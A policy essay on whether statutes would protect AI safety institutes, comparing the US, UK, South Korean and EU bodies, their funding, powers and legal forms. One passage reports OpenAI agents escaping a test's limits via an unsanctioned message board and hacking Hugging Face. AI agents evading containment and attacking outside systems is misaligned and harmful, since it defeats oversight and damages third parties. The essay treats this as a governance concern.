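In September 2026 the Korean institute had six people doing technical evaluations, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026). The newspaper also reported that the institute had much less money and computing power than its British, American and Japanese counterparts.

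These figures may count different kinds of staff. The British government had reported only "more than 100" researchers in January, so the 200 may include people in other jobs. But of the three institutes, the only one named in an Act has by far the fewest evaluators, and different definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The institute's small staff doesn't mean the Act held it back. Kim had already acknowledged a staff shortage when the institute opened, and South Korea has a smaller economy than Britain or the United States. There is also no comparable staffing figure from before January 2026, so it is hard to tell whether the institute has grown since the Act took effect.

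The government's spending plans suggest that safety is still a low priority. It planned 27.4 billion won (roughly $20 million) for AI safety and trust in 2027, compared with more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). Lee Ju-hee, a ruling-party lawmaker, asked at a parliamentary audit in October whether the government was only pressing the accelerator. The ministry said it would announce safety measures in December.

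The 27.4 billion won is for safety and trust as a whole, so the institute may receive much less. The Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, raising the science ministry's total by 24.8% to 29.7 trillion won, including 9.4 trillion for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The reported totals don't give a separate figure for the institute.

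Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth* found that only two of the government's 533 AI projects in 2026 directly addressed potential harms. That count probably understates the government's work on those harms, because the media regulator runs both projects and the count seems to leave out the safety institute's research.

### The EU AI Office

The European AI Office began much as the British institute did. The European Commission set it up on its own authority, without a vote in the European Parliament, through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The AI Act was still waiting for formal adoption, and the Commission wanted to start preparing for it.

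The decision made the Office part of the Commission's department for digital policy. Its staff were to be officials already working on AI or redeployed within the department, and its operating money was to come from an existing EU technology programme. According to a footnote, the Office isn't a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules.

The Commission told the Office to develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose AI models, watch for unforeseen risks and investigate possible breaches of the coming rules. It also told the Office to help speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI and contribute to Europe's competitiveness, so the Office has to promote the industry while investigating some of its biggest companies.

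The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives the Commission sole power to enforce the EU's rules on developers of general-purpose models and requires it to entrust that work to the AI Office. The Act names the Office but does not make it a separate legal body. It defines the Office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission.

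The enforcement powers work roughly like this:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the technical documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to check whether it is following the rules.
- Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model itself if that information isn't enough, or to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.
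- Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to comply with the rules or reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to a model for an evaluation is one of the grounds for a fine.

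Developers' duties under these rules began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed in August 2026. Lee compares South Korea's maximum fine with an EU maximum of €35 million, but that figure applies to banned uses of AI. For a model developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the EU limit would be $600 million.

The Office therefore has a legal way to get access to a model when its developer refuses, which the American centre and the British institute lack. But the Act doesn't require developers to give the Office a model before release. Developers must evaluate their most powerful models themselves, and the Office can step in if it needs more information or suspects a serious risk. American and British testers often see models earlier, by agreement with the developers.

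The Act also covers only models that developers put on the EU market. Like a British law on compulsory testing, it would probably not apply to a model that a company kept in the United States.

Access to a model is also of limited use without people who can test it. The 2024 decision requires the Office to work with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, another Commission service, on evaluating and testing models. With the Centre's help and the option of appointing outside experts, the Commission could use its powers with a small team of its own. The Office could then enforce the rules for years without building much technical capacity.

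### Recognition and powers

The table compares the two bodies on the four things that people mean by a statutory footing.

| | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | The Act names the institute, but the minister "may" establish it | A Commission decision established the Office; the AI Act treats it as part of the Commission |
| Mission and duties | Six research and support activities | Enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, on the Commission's behalf |
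| Powers over companies | None of its own; the minister handles enforcement | Requests for information, access to models, restrictions and fines, through the Commission |
| Money | The government "may" fund it | Redeployed staff and an existing programme; no guaranteed sum |

South Korea's law mainly recognises a body, while the EU's mainly confers powers. Neither guarantees a budget.

Korean law mentions the safety institute more clearly than EU law mentions the European Office, but the Office might be harder to abolish. The Commission set up the Office by its own decision and reserved the right to revise that decision after the AI Act passed. But if it broke up the Office, it would still have to supervise developers and would need staff to do so. If a Korean minister closed the safety institute, the ministry would still have to enforce the AI Basic Act, but it could do that without a team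 of safety researchers.

### What the short record shows

The Korean institute has already survived a change of president. Yoon Suk Yeol's government opened it less than a week before he declared martial law, which led to his removal. Lee Jae Myung, from the opposing party, won the election in June 2025 and kept the institute. But the Act didn't take effect until the following January, and Lee had no obvious reason to close the institute, since his own party had held the majority in the Assembly that passed the Act.

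Another body named in the same Act, the National AI Committee, did change. The new government expanded it and renamed it the National AI Strategy Committee by presidential decree in September 2025, ITIF reported. KLRI's contents list for the Act as amended in January 2026 uses the new name. The government didn't have to defy a law in force to make the change, and the Assembly evidently didn't mind. Naming a body in a statute gives it little protection when the government and the legislature both want to change it.

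Some of the rules for the Korean institute are in a decree, which the government can change more easily than an Act. The draft decree, published in November 2025, covered how the government would designate and run the institute, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation*. The government issued the final decree in January 2026 and had amended it by July, but there is no sign that the changes weakened the institute.

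The European record is shorter still, since the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months by early December 2026. A new Commission couldn't abolish those powers alone, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, would have to agree to amend the AI Act. But it could leave the Office short of staff or decline to open investigations without changing the law. So far the Office has worked only under a Commission that wanted the Act.

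## Whether a statute would have protected the institutes

The main argument for codifying the American institute in 2024 was that a law would stop the next president from closing or redirecting it. If Congress had passed the Senate committee's version of S. 4178 and Biden had signed it in early January 2025, Trump's officials would have broken the law by officially renaming the institute, but nearly everything else they did over the next two years would still have been legal.

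British ministers never published a draft of their bill, so there is no text to test in the same way for the UK institute.

### The 2024 text against later events

The table compares the bill, as U.S. Congress printed it in December 2024, with what happened to the institute afterwards.

| Event | What the bill says | Effect of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| New names for the institute (2025 and 2026) and its consortium (2026) | Sets both names | Illegal as official names |
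| New mission statement (2025) | The mission is to help develop voluntary best practices; the seven functions are not a complete list | Almost all legal |
| Departures of three directors | Creates no director's post | None |
| Dismissals and resignations | Sets no minimum staff; doubles NIST's quota of special hires to 30 | None on dismissals; some help with hiring |
| Budget held at $10 million | Gives no sum for the institute | None |
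| Access to more companies' models | Leaves access voluntary | None |
| Cyber testing scheme led by other agencies (2026) | Gives the institute no exclusive role | None |
| Plan to move senior staff to the White House (2026) | Keeps the institute inside NIST; only the institute and the company may see confidential material | Legal, but harder |
| Halt in publication (2026) | Requires published security guidance, but not published evaluations | Partly illegal |

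The bill would most clearly have protected the institute's legal name, because it says the institute "shall be known as" the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. But a president can work around a legal name. In September 2025 Trump authorised the Defense Department to use "Department of War" as a secondary title, although only Congress can change its legal name. Howard Lutnick could likewise have used a new name for the institute and left the old one in the US Code.

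The bill's most important guarantee was that the institute would exist, and would stay inside NIST, until Congress decided otherwise. Trump's officials did not try to close the institute, and under the bill they might have been the ones to set it up. NIST would have had 90 days, until early April 2025, to establish it, and the section does not specify that the existing institute would meet this requirement. Biden's officials would have had about two weeks of that period before they left office.

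The mission clause would hardly have restricted Lutnick. The bill's list of functions begins with the word "include", so he could have added others. Under the bill, the institute could have assessed any AI system using public information, which covers its evaluation of DeepSeek. Opposing burdensome foreign regulation isn't on the list, but another part of the bill would have directed the government to promote American technical standards abroad.

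Collin Burns's removal within days of his appointment would also have been legal under the bill. Even the April version, which created the position of director, set no fixed term and no limits on dismissal.

The confidentiality clause might have made the most practical difference. An official who moved from the institute to the White House would probably have lost the right to see companies' confidential material, and former colleagues could not lawfully have passed it on. Developers had an interest in enforcing this and could do so by refusing to share more material. But the clause also excluded the NSA, which would have given Trump another reason to leave the institute out of his June 2026 testing scheme.

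One of the institute's functions was "developing and publishing" tools and guidelines to help people protect the systems used to build AI models, so stopping that work completely would have been hard to defend. But the NIST director could have kept every evaluation private, because the wording was that he "may" release aggregated information with identifying details removed, which allowed release but did not require it.

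### Other bodies in law, and one that was not

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is the usual warning that a statute does little for an agency without funding. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to advise members on science and technology. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, they stopped funding it, and it closed in September 1995. They never repealed the Act, so Congress could reopen the office just by funding it, but it has not done so in three decades. OTA belonged to Congress, so its closure offers little evidence about whether a statute would protect an institute from a president.

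Republicans also targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department that year, and the outcomes did not match the strength of each agency's legal basis. According to Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Republicans eliminated the Bureau of Mines along with its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its people and work moved to the US Geological Survey, which survived. Congress had created the Bureau of Mines by statute in 1910, while the Interior Secretary had created the Biological Service by administrative order in 1993. The Biological Service kept more of its technical capacity despite its weaker legal basis, because the Geological Survey could take in its scientists.

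The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a closer comparison because the threat came from the executive. Trump signed the Act that created it in 2018. It had a large budget and a director's post that required Senate confirmation, neither of which the institute would have had under S. 4178. It still lost about a third of its staff in 2025, roughly 1,000 people, through dismissals, buyouts and resignations, and had no confirmed director from Trump's inauguration to the end of that year. CISA kept its name and legal duties, and in June 2026 Trump gave it a role in his new scheme for testing models. But an AI institute that lost a third of its evaluators might not be able to test much.

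Another example is the Minority Business Development Agency, which, like the institute, is part of the Commerce Department. President Nixon created its predecessor by executive order in 1969, and Congress codified the agency in 2021. In March 2025, less than four years later, Trump ordered it and several other bodies to eliminate whatever the law didn't require and cut the rest to the legal minimum. Within weeks the department had dismissed most of the agency's staff or put them on leave.

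That order shows that a statute helps, but perhaps only a little. Officials had to identify the work that Congress had required, and they could eliminate everything else. If Trump had included the institute in the order, S. 4178 would have given it some required work to keep, but a handful of people could have done the minimum.

Advisory bodies are even easier to neglect. Legislation sponsored by Todd Young and Maria Cantwell created the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. In February 2026, FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reported that the committee had not held a public meeting since Trump took office. It may have met privately, but a committee that mainly advises the government is of little use if nobody convenes it.

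By contrast, the National AI Research Resource pilot, which gives researchers access to computing power and data, survived without an Act. The National Science Foundation launched it in January 2024 to carry out part of Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked the order a year later, but the foundation continued the pilot, and his AI Action Plan called for putting the resource on a more lasting footing. The pilot probably survived because universities wanted it, companies contributed to it, and few people in either party objected to giving American scientists more computing power. The foundation also had its own legal authority to support research, much as NIST had some authority for the institute's work.

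These are a few cases out of hundreds, and a different selection might make statutes look more protective. Still, they make it hard to argue that an Act alone would have preserved the institute's staff.

### How officials weaken a body without repealing its law

The simplest way to weaken an institute that has a statutory basis is to leave it short of money. Congress can decline to appropriate any, and a president can try not to spend what Congress has appropriated. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president delay spending for up to 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel it. In August 2025 President Trump sent Congress such a request for $4.9 billion of foreign aid, so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days were up. Aid groups sued, but in September the Supreme Court let him keep withholding about $4 billion, finding that the 1974 Act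 probably barred their suit. The head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, can sue under that Act, but before 2025 the office had done so only once.

The institute's $10 million is too little to attract much of a fight. If Commerce officials had quietly spent only half of it, the institute would have lost severe amounts of capacity, but outsiders would have had trouble noticing.

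Dismissing staff is quicker, particularly in a young organisation where many employees are on probation. The law that creates a body rarely specifies how many people it must employ. Officials can also freeze hiring, reassign specialists to other work, or make the workplace unpleasant enough that people resign, which is easier when researchers can earn several times as much at an AI company.

An administration may also leave senior posts empty or fill them with acting officials, who usually have less authority with other agencies. NIST's director has run the AI centre alongside his main job since July 2026. This arrangement would have complied with the 2024 bill, under which the director was expected to be in charge of the institute.

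Even when officials clearly break a statute, a court can stop them only if someone is able to sue. American courts hear a case only if the person who sues has suffered a specific injury, a requirement known as standing. In April 2025 the Supreme Court paused an order to rehire about 16,000 probationary federal employees because the non-profit groups that sued had probably not shown standing. Dismissed employees can challenge their own dismissals, but they usually have to go to a separate employment board, which may take a long time.

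The minority business agency fared better because 21 states sued to defend it and several other bodies. The states could point to money and services they stood to lose, and a federal judge ruled in November 2025 that the administration had acted unlawfully. This is good evidence that a statute can matter, since without one the states would have had a much weaker case. But the agency had lost months of work by the time of the ruling.

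A suitable plaintiff is harder to find for the AI institute. The institute gives out little money, and the public it protects is too broad a group to have standing. A developer might object if officials leaked its confidential material, but it probably wouldn't sue over less thorough government testing of its model. Members of Congress usually lack standing to enforce laws they voted for.

Courts would also have had limited power to enforce the statute. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that judges can make an agency take a specific step the law requires, but cannot supervise how well it carries out a broad duty. A judge could therefore have ordered NIST to establish the institute within 90 days or consult the consortium every quarter. The duty of "assessing artificial intelligence systems" is much vaguer, and one assessment a year might have satisfied a court.

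### Research on which agencies survive

Lewis's study is the best-known evidence that statutes help. He used an official directory, the United States Government Manual, to follow 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them no longer existed. Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

He estimated each agency's hazard rate, which is its chance of ending in a given year if it has lasted until then. In his model, creation by legislation has a coefficient of −0.73, which multiplies the hazard rate by *e*^−0.73, or about 0.48. Agencies created by legislation therefore face roughly half the yearly risk of agencies created by executive action. The risk is about 67% higher when the president is from a different party than the president in office when the agency began, and about twice as high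 when one party controls both the White House and Congress.

The institute faced both of those political conditions in January 2025. According to Lewis's coefficients, together they would have made closure about 3.3 times as likely as under Biden, or about 1.6 times as likely if the institute had also gained a statute. This rough calculation suggests that a statute would have offset much of the election's effect, but not all of it.

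An earlier study by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found no difference between the two kinds of agency. Lewis argues that Kaufman's sample favoured durable agencies, partly because it left out agencies that the government both created and closed between 1923 and 1973. That objection seems fair.

Either study is harder to apply to the AI institute. Lewis excluded research institutions, advisory bodies and offices too small for the directory, so he would probably have left out the institute. He also measured whether agencies ended, not whether they could still do their jobs. He did not count a simple name change as a termination, so an institute that became CAISI and lost half its evaluators would be a survivor in his data, as would CISA.

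Some of the apparent benefit of a statute may also come from the support that made it possible. Congress tends to pass laws for bodies that already have powerful supporters, and those supporters might protect them without a law. Lewis adjusts for whether an agency was temporary and whether it had its own budget line, but not for how popular it was.

The same problem makes it hard to tell whether S. 4178 would have protected the institute. To become law, the bill would have needed enough support to overcome Ted Cruz's opposition. An institute with that much support might have kept its reports and senior staff in 2026 even without a statute.

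*Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) covers 723 British arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008, of which 420 ended. The sample includes expert committees, regulators and grant-giving bodies, but not units inside departments. Executive public bodies and departments without a minister had 54% of the yearly risk of ending that advisory bodies had. This compares legal forms but does not quite test the effect of having an Act, because ministers can set up some executive bodies without one. Both types also tend to have more staff and money than advisory bodies, which makes them more expensive to close.

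Greasley and Hanretty found almost no tendency for new governments to close bodies that their opponents had created, although they had expected one. A body's function mattered more. Regulators faced about half the risk of closure that bodies representing interest groups did, perhaps because investors would lose confidence if ministers kept abolishing regulators. Bodies that provided technical expertise faced about three-quarters of the risk that interest-group bodies did, but that result was statistically weak. A testing institute is more like a technical body than a regulator.

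*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) reached a different conclusion about executive agencies, which remain legally part of a department. It found that between 1989 and 2012 ministers tended to close agencies created by previous ministers, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets did not make closure more likely, and the replacements did no better. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget had some protection.

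The two British studies measure politics differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. Greasley and Hanretty looked at how far a government's position on the left–right scale had moved since the body began, while James and colleagues looked at changes of minister and prime minister as well as of government. Distance from ministers may also explain the contrast, since a minister can close an executive agency alone but may need Parliament to close an arm's-length body. If so, the UK institute would have been safer in the form Peter Kyle promised in November 2024. It is a unit inside a department, gets a lot of press coverage and is funded through the government's spending reviews, all of which look like disadvantages in James and colleagues' results. So far, though, it has survived changes of minister, prime minister and party.

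An agency created by statute can survive and still lose responsibilities, as Britain's Food Standards Agency did. Parliament passed an Act to create it in 1999 after a series of food scares. According to Greasley and Hanretty, the press reported in 2010 that a new government was considering abolishing it. The agency survived, but ministers took back responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food was what sellers said it was. A few years later, consumers learned that ready meals labelled as beef contained horse meat, and the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes.

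A British Act would also protect less than an American one, because the government usually has the Commons majority to repeal it. In March 2025 Keir Starmer announced that he would abolish NHS England, a statutory body that ran much of the health service, and planned to cut about half its staff. Parliament still had to pass a law to abolish it, but few people doubted that he could get it passed.

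### What a law would have added

The best argument for the 2024 bill is about how members of Congress and officials would have behaved, since courts could have enforced few of its clauses. Trump would have had to ask Congress for a new law to close the institute, and Young, a Republican who had sponsored the old one, would have had good reason to object. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians already hesitate to terminate agencies because the decision is irreversible and replacing an agency is expensive. That may help explain why Trump kept the institute even though no statute required him to. A statute would have made closing it harder, which could have mattered more under a president who was determined to do so.

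A statute would also have strengthened the institute's case for funding. Lewis argues that statutory agencies are better able to win support on the committees that write their laws and the ones that fund them. Members who voted to create an agency tend to want it to succeed and have a reason to ask about it at hearings. House rules also let a member object to spending on a body that no law authorizes, though leaders often waive those rules. An Act that created the institute without naming a sum would have removed that objection. The gap between $10 million and the $100 million that Jay Obernolte wanted is so large that even a slightly better chance of getting the larger sum would have been valuable.

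A statute would also have made oversight easier. When members of Congress asked in August 2026 why the centre had stopped publishing reports, officials could treat it as a question about policy. If the law had required at least some of those reports, members could have asked the department's inspector general whether officials were breaking it. The bill's annual report to Congress would have covered only consortium members' contributions, but congressional staff could at least have noticed if it was missing.

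Legal status would probably have helped most directly with recruitment. A researcher considering a job at the institute in late 2024 had to wonder whether it would exist in six months. The bill would have removed that doubt, and its larger quota of special hires would have let NIST offer better terms to more researchers. People in the field talk to each other, so a few good early appointments might have led to more. But the law couldn't have reassured anyone who saw the White House dismiss Burns for having worked at Anthropic.

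These benefits are plausible, and most would not show up in a study of agency closures. They would also have built up slowly. An institute that got its statute in January 2025 would have had no time to win supporters on the appropriations committees before the dismissals began in February.

### What a law could have locked in

A statute would have protected only the mission written into it, and Cantwell and Young had to negotiate the text of their 2024 bill with people who did not want a safety institute. They ended up with a mission to help develop voluntary best practices. A director who wanted to shrink the testing programme could have cited that mission as justification. Because the bill did not become law, Lutnick was free to give the centre a mission that emphasised testing more than the bill did.

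Section 304, the clause Cruz had added on race, sex and AI, would have caused more trouble. Among other things, it would have barred agencies from promoting reviews of developers' data to see whether the data matched the government's view of bias or misinformation. Trump's AI Action Plan pointed NIST in the same direction in July 2025. A later president can drop the plan without Congress, but would have needed Congress to repeal section 304 if it had become law.

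The institute's supporters could have been stuck with a flawed statute for years, since they have found it hard enough to pass one bill. They might reply that a flawed statute is a starting point that Congress can amend, as it has already amended section 278h-1.

Legal protection might also invite a different kind of interference. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, a study of every agency in Sweden's executive administration between 1960 and 2014, argues that governments often reorganise agencies precisely to undo the insulation that previous governments gave them. A president who can't close an office may move its important work elsewhere. Trump did something like this with his June 2026 testing scheme, and he would have had more reason to do it if the institute had been harder to control.

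A stronger law could have dealt with many of these weaknesses by giving the director a fixed term, requiring a minimum number of published evaluations, and letting the institute charge fees so that it depended less on annual appropriations. But each of these protections would have given Cruz another reason to object, and he had already tried to remove the institute from a bill that had almost none of them.

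## What a statute costs in speed and flexibility

Britain had an AI safety institute about seven months after ministers announced the taskforce it grew out of. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, took just over three years from its first announcement, partly because ministers chose to create it by Act of Parliament.

A statute might do more than slow an institute down. The institute's tasks could go out of date, its staff would have more reports to write, and companies might become warier of it. There is little evidence for some of these drawbacks, and careful drafting can avoid several of them.

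### Time in the legislature

The government first described its plan for ARIA in December 2019, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022). It introduced the bill on 2 March 2021. The bill had only 14 sections and the government had a large majority, but passing it still took almost a year. The Commons finished with it in June, the Lords did not debate its principles until November, and it received royal assent on 24 February 2022. Ministers then took another eleven months to bring its operating provisions into force, according to the notes to UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022).

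The AI institutes would not have had to wait like this, because they were already open and could have kept testing models while legislators argued. For them, the bigger drawback is the political attention a statute requires. A government can pass only so many bills in a session, and people with other aims try to use a bill about AI to achieve them. The issue of copyright held up the British plan, and Ted Cruz got his clause on race and sex into the American one.

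The Tony Blair Institute told ministers in September 2024 not to rush, because a hurried bill might be excessive or badly targeted. It suggested introducing the bill in early 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, but ministers reportedly postponed it that February.

### Tasks and definitions that go out of date

Maria Cantwell and Todd Young's 2024 bill, S. 4178, has a definition that became outdated. The April version gave the institute the job of "blue-teaming", which usually means defending a system against attack. That version defines it as looking for weaknesses in a working network, and suggesting fixes, for anyone who needs an independent review of an AI system's network security, which treats the AI system as the thing to protect.

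In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. They had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The definition doesn't cover Hugging Face's need to defend its network against someone else's AI, and it only loosely fits OpenAI's need to contain its own agents.

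An outdated definition would probably have caused some arguments among lawyers, but the institute could still have worked on both problems. Another part of the April version directed it to develop ways of finding vulnerabilities in foundation models, and the blue-teaming task mentioned working with industry on "risks and negative impacts".

The list of security risks for the testbeds to examine, also in the committee's replacement text, held up much better. It included AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own, two years before the Hugging Face attack. It left out AI that conducts AI research by itself, which House members added to H.R. 9363 in 2026. But the Future of Life Institute pointed out that officials could add to the list as new risks emerged. Because the list was only a set of examples, they would not have had to go back to Congress.

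Some tasks in a bill go out of date because someone finishes them. The April version would have required the institute to write guidelines on generative AI for NIST's risk framework, although Biden's executive order had already given NIST until 26 July 2024 to do so. Five days after that deadline, the committee approved a replacement version that no longer listed the task among the institute's functions.

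### Reports, boards and changes of mission

The 2024 bills would have added some paperwork. The Senate bill required the institute to report on little beyond its consortium, while the House bill required a yearly report on the centre's budget, goals and measures of progress. The Future of Life Institute preferred the House version because it would have let Congress see what the whole centre was doing and spending.

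Running a separate legal body takes more work than producing a report. ARIA has to keep its own accounts and employ a chief finance officer. Its Act requires at least four executive members and a majority of non-executives, so its board needs at least nine people. South Korea's institute has fewer technical evaluators than that. A unit inside a ministry can use the ministry's accountants and lawyers. These duties look manageable for an institute the size of Britain's, but nobody seems to have measured how much of its time they would take.

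A statute could cause a more serious problem when the institute's mission needs to change. Peter Kyle renamed the British institute and changed its priorities in February 2025 without a bill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri now want it to help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, for example by working out what skills those firms need before they test AI used in critical infrastructure. They acknowledge that ministers would have to widen the institute's remit. Ministers can now do that themselves, but if a narrow Act set the remit, widening it might take another Act.

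Howard Lutnick used the same freedom to rewrite the American institute's mission. Any clause that stopped a hostile minister from changing the mission would also slow down a minister who wanted to improve it.

### How the British institute hires quickly

The British institute has found a way to hire specialists fast without an Act of its own. Departments normally have to fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition. In 2024 the institute went to the regulator of these appointments and explained that the people it wanted were used to going from application to starting work in about a week. The regulator describes what happened next in the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026):

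- The institute's department argued that the team had to work quickly towards an urgent goal and that the government had too few people with the right skills.
- The commission agreed to "Class Approvals", under which the institute could hire a small number of people for certain types of job without open competition. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews.
- The commission monitored the results. As the institute's reporting improved, it let the department make more of these appointments.
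- It publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

The commission has since offered the arrangement to other public bodies. This is a regulator's account of its own success, and it does not say how many people were hired or how long each appointment took. The exceptions are also meant to bring in skills for a fixed period, so they are less useful for keeping staff.

The institute still relied on a statute unrelated to AI, section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, which lets the commission make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. The AI Security Institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, while non-technical recruits must meet the civil service's nationality rules.

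The American centre has no statute of its own either, but its hiring is still slow. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), federal hiring usually takes months, and the government has no good way to bring in outside AI security experts for short periods during a crisis. A law sets NIST's quota of specially hired experts, and raising it would take another law, so in this case legislation would make the centre more flexible. The Future of Life Institute thought even the Senate bill's 30 places were too few, and wanted the director to be able to exceed the limit when the workload justified it.

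### Should the tester also enforce the rules?

The Tony Blair Institute wanted Parliament to make the British institute an independent technical body with "operational freedom and limited political control", but not a regulator. It argued that companies and officials respect the institute for its expertise, as they do NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and that it would lose their trust if it started punishing people.

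Under this proposal the institute would develop tests, promote international standards, help outside assessors check developers' work and publish reports on whether developers were following the rules. Existing regulators would enforce those rules, and a new regulator might join them later. Until then, ministers could have powers to impose penalties. The Tony Blair Institute cited the National Data Guardian as a possible model. The guardian is legally independent of the health department and issues guidance, while the Information Commissioner's Office has the regulatory powers.

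The government had planned to make the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation independent but never did. The Tony Blair Institute thought this had made the centre less effective and that ministers should avoid repeating the failure.

One weakness of the proposal is that a developer could still face a penalty because of what the institute found, since ministers would base penalties on the institute's evidence and the institute would share information with regulators. Companies might not care much whether the institute or another body imposes the penalty. People from Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Scale AI were among the paper's contributors, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it. AI companies have an interest in a tester that can't punish them, but they also know better than most what would make them stop cooperating.

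Critics think reliance on voluntary cooperation is the main weakness. The Future of Life Institute expected it to limit what the bodies in both 2024 bills could achieve. In September 2026, Onwurah asked the minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from British testers. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the British institute got its access back after 17 days, but companies' goodwill is "no longer certain".

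That episode counts against the Tony Blair Institute's argument. The British government's institute was the kind of non-regulatory partner the paper recommended, and it still lost access because of pressure from a foreign government. But the episode doesn't show that enforcement powers would have worked better, since a British law would have been hard to apply to a model that Anthropic kept in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the government's institute should instead depend less on early access and do more other work.

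There is little direct evidence on whether enforcement powers make developers less cooperative, and the EU's powers over developers are only a few months old. Until there is more evidence, a separate regulator like the one the Commons business committee wants seems the safer choice. It could demand access when a company refuses, while the institute could keep its informal relationships with companies. But the regulator would need its own experts to understand the institute's findings, and the Tony Blair Institute expected a new regulatory body to take several years to set up.

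### What the ARIA Act allows

ARIA's Act avoids many of the drawbacks of legislation because it specifies little about the agency's work. The UK Parliament gave ARIA the functions of conducting scientific research, developing and exploiting scientific knowledge, and sharing that knowledge. ARIA may do these things itself or pay others to do them, in Britain or abroad. It may also give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but will probably fail.

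Nearly everything the AI institute does, including testing models and publishing tools, would fit within ARIA's three functions. Ministers who wanted a flexible Act for the institute in 2024 could therefore have copied ARIA's recent one. But ARIA's functions are things it "may" do, so an AI institute with the same wording could stop testing models and study something else.

The table compares the two bodies.

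| | AI Security Institute | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Unit inside the Cabinet Office | Separate corporation, outside the Crown |
| Staff | Civil servants; hiring without open competition needs the regulator's approval | Its own employees; ministers must consent to pay |
| Buying equipment and services | Government procurement rules apply | Excluded from the 2015 procurement regulations |
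| Freedom of information | Covered | Not covered |
| Closure | A decision by ministers | Ministers cannot dissolve it by regulations until 2032 |

The procurement exclusion would suit an institute that needs large amounts of computing power at short notice. Pay might matter even more. *Director AISI*, an advertisement for the head of Britain's AI Security Institute, offered between £100,000 and £162,500. ARIA paid its chief executive about £450,000 in the year to March 2024, according to Democracy for Sale, a newsletter that investigates British politics. The jobs are different, but the gap shows how much a statutory body outside the civil service can pay.

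Section 8 lets ministers dissolve ARIA by regulations, but only from late February 2032, ten years after the Act passed. They must first consult ARIA, and both Houses must approve the regulations. The ten-year protection is limited, because a government could still pass a new Act to close ARIA sooner. Ministers could also leave it without money, since they "may" give it grants but do not have to. After 2032 ARIA will be easier to close than most statutory bodies, because ministers will not need a new Act.

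ARIA's executives have stronger protection than the centre's leaders would have under any of the American bills to codify it. The chair appoints the executives, and ministers can block or remove one only on national security grounds. A similar rule would have made it harder for the White House to remove Collin Burns over his former employer, though officials might have called that a security matter. The chair has much less protection, because ministers can dismiss the chair on any grounds they consider appropriate.

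### Complaints about ARIA's accountability

Most of the early complaints were about secrecy. Officials argued that ARIA would receive so many freedom-of-information requests for its size that they would be "inhibiting". But openDemocracy's *Labour calls on government to come clean in secrecy row* cites research by the Campaign for Freedom of Information, which found that similar research councils received fewer than 50 a year on average. An agency with £800 million to spend could have coped with that many.

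The business department then refused to release the evidence behind the exemption. The Information Commissioner ruled that the department could not withhold it, but Parliament had already passed the Act by the time 5 Essex Chambers' *Looking Behind the Curtain* reported the ruling in May 2022. Campaigners also pointed out that the American agency on which ministers had modelled ARIA is subject to freedom-of-information law, and that British law already exempts material that would harm commercial or research interests (Statewatch's *New research agency must not be exempt from freedom of information law*).

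ARIA is open to some scrutiny. The head of the National Audit Office examines its accounts, ministers must put its annual report before Parliament, and ARIA (2026) lists contracts and grants worth more than £25,000. Hansard's *ARIA* (2025) records that the Lords were told in July 2025 that it also publishes its replies to requests for environmental information. But ARIA chooses much of what it discloses, and outsiders cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to request the rest.

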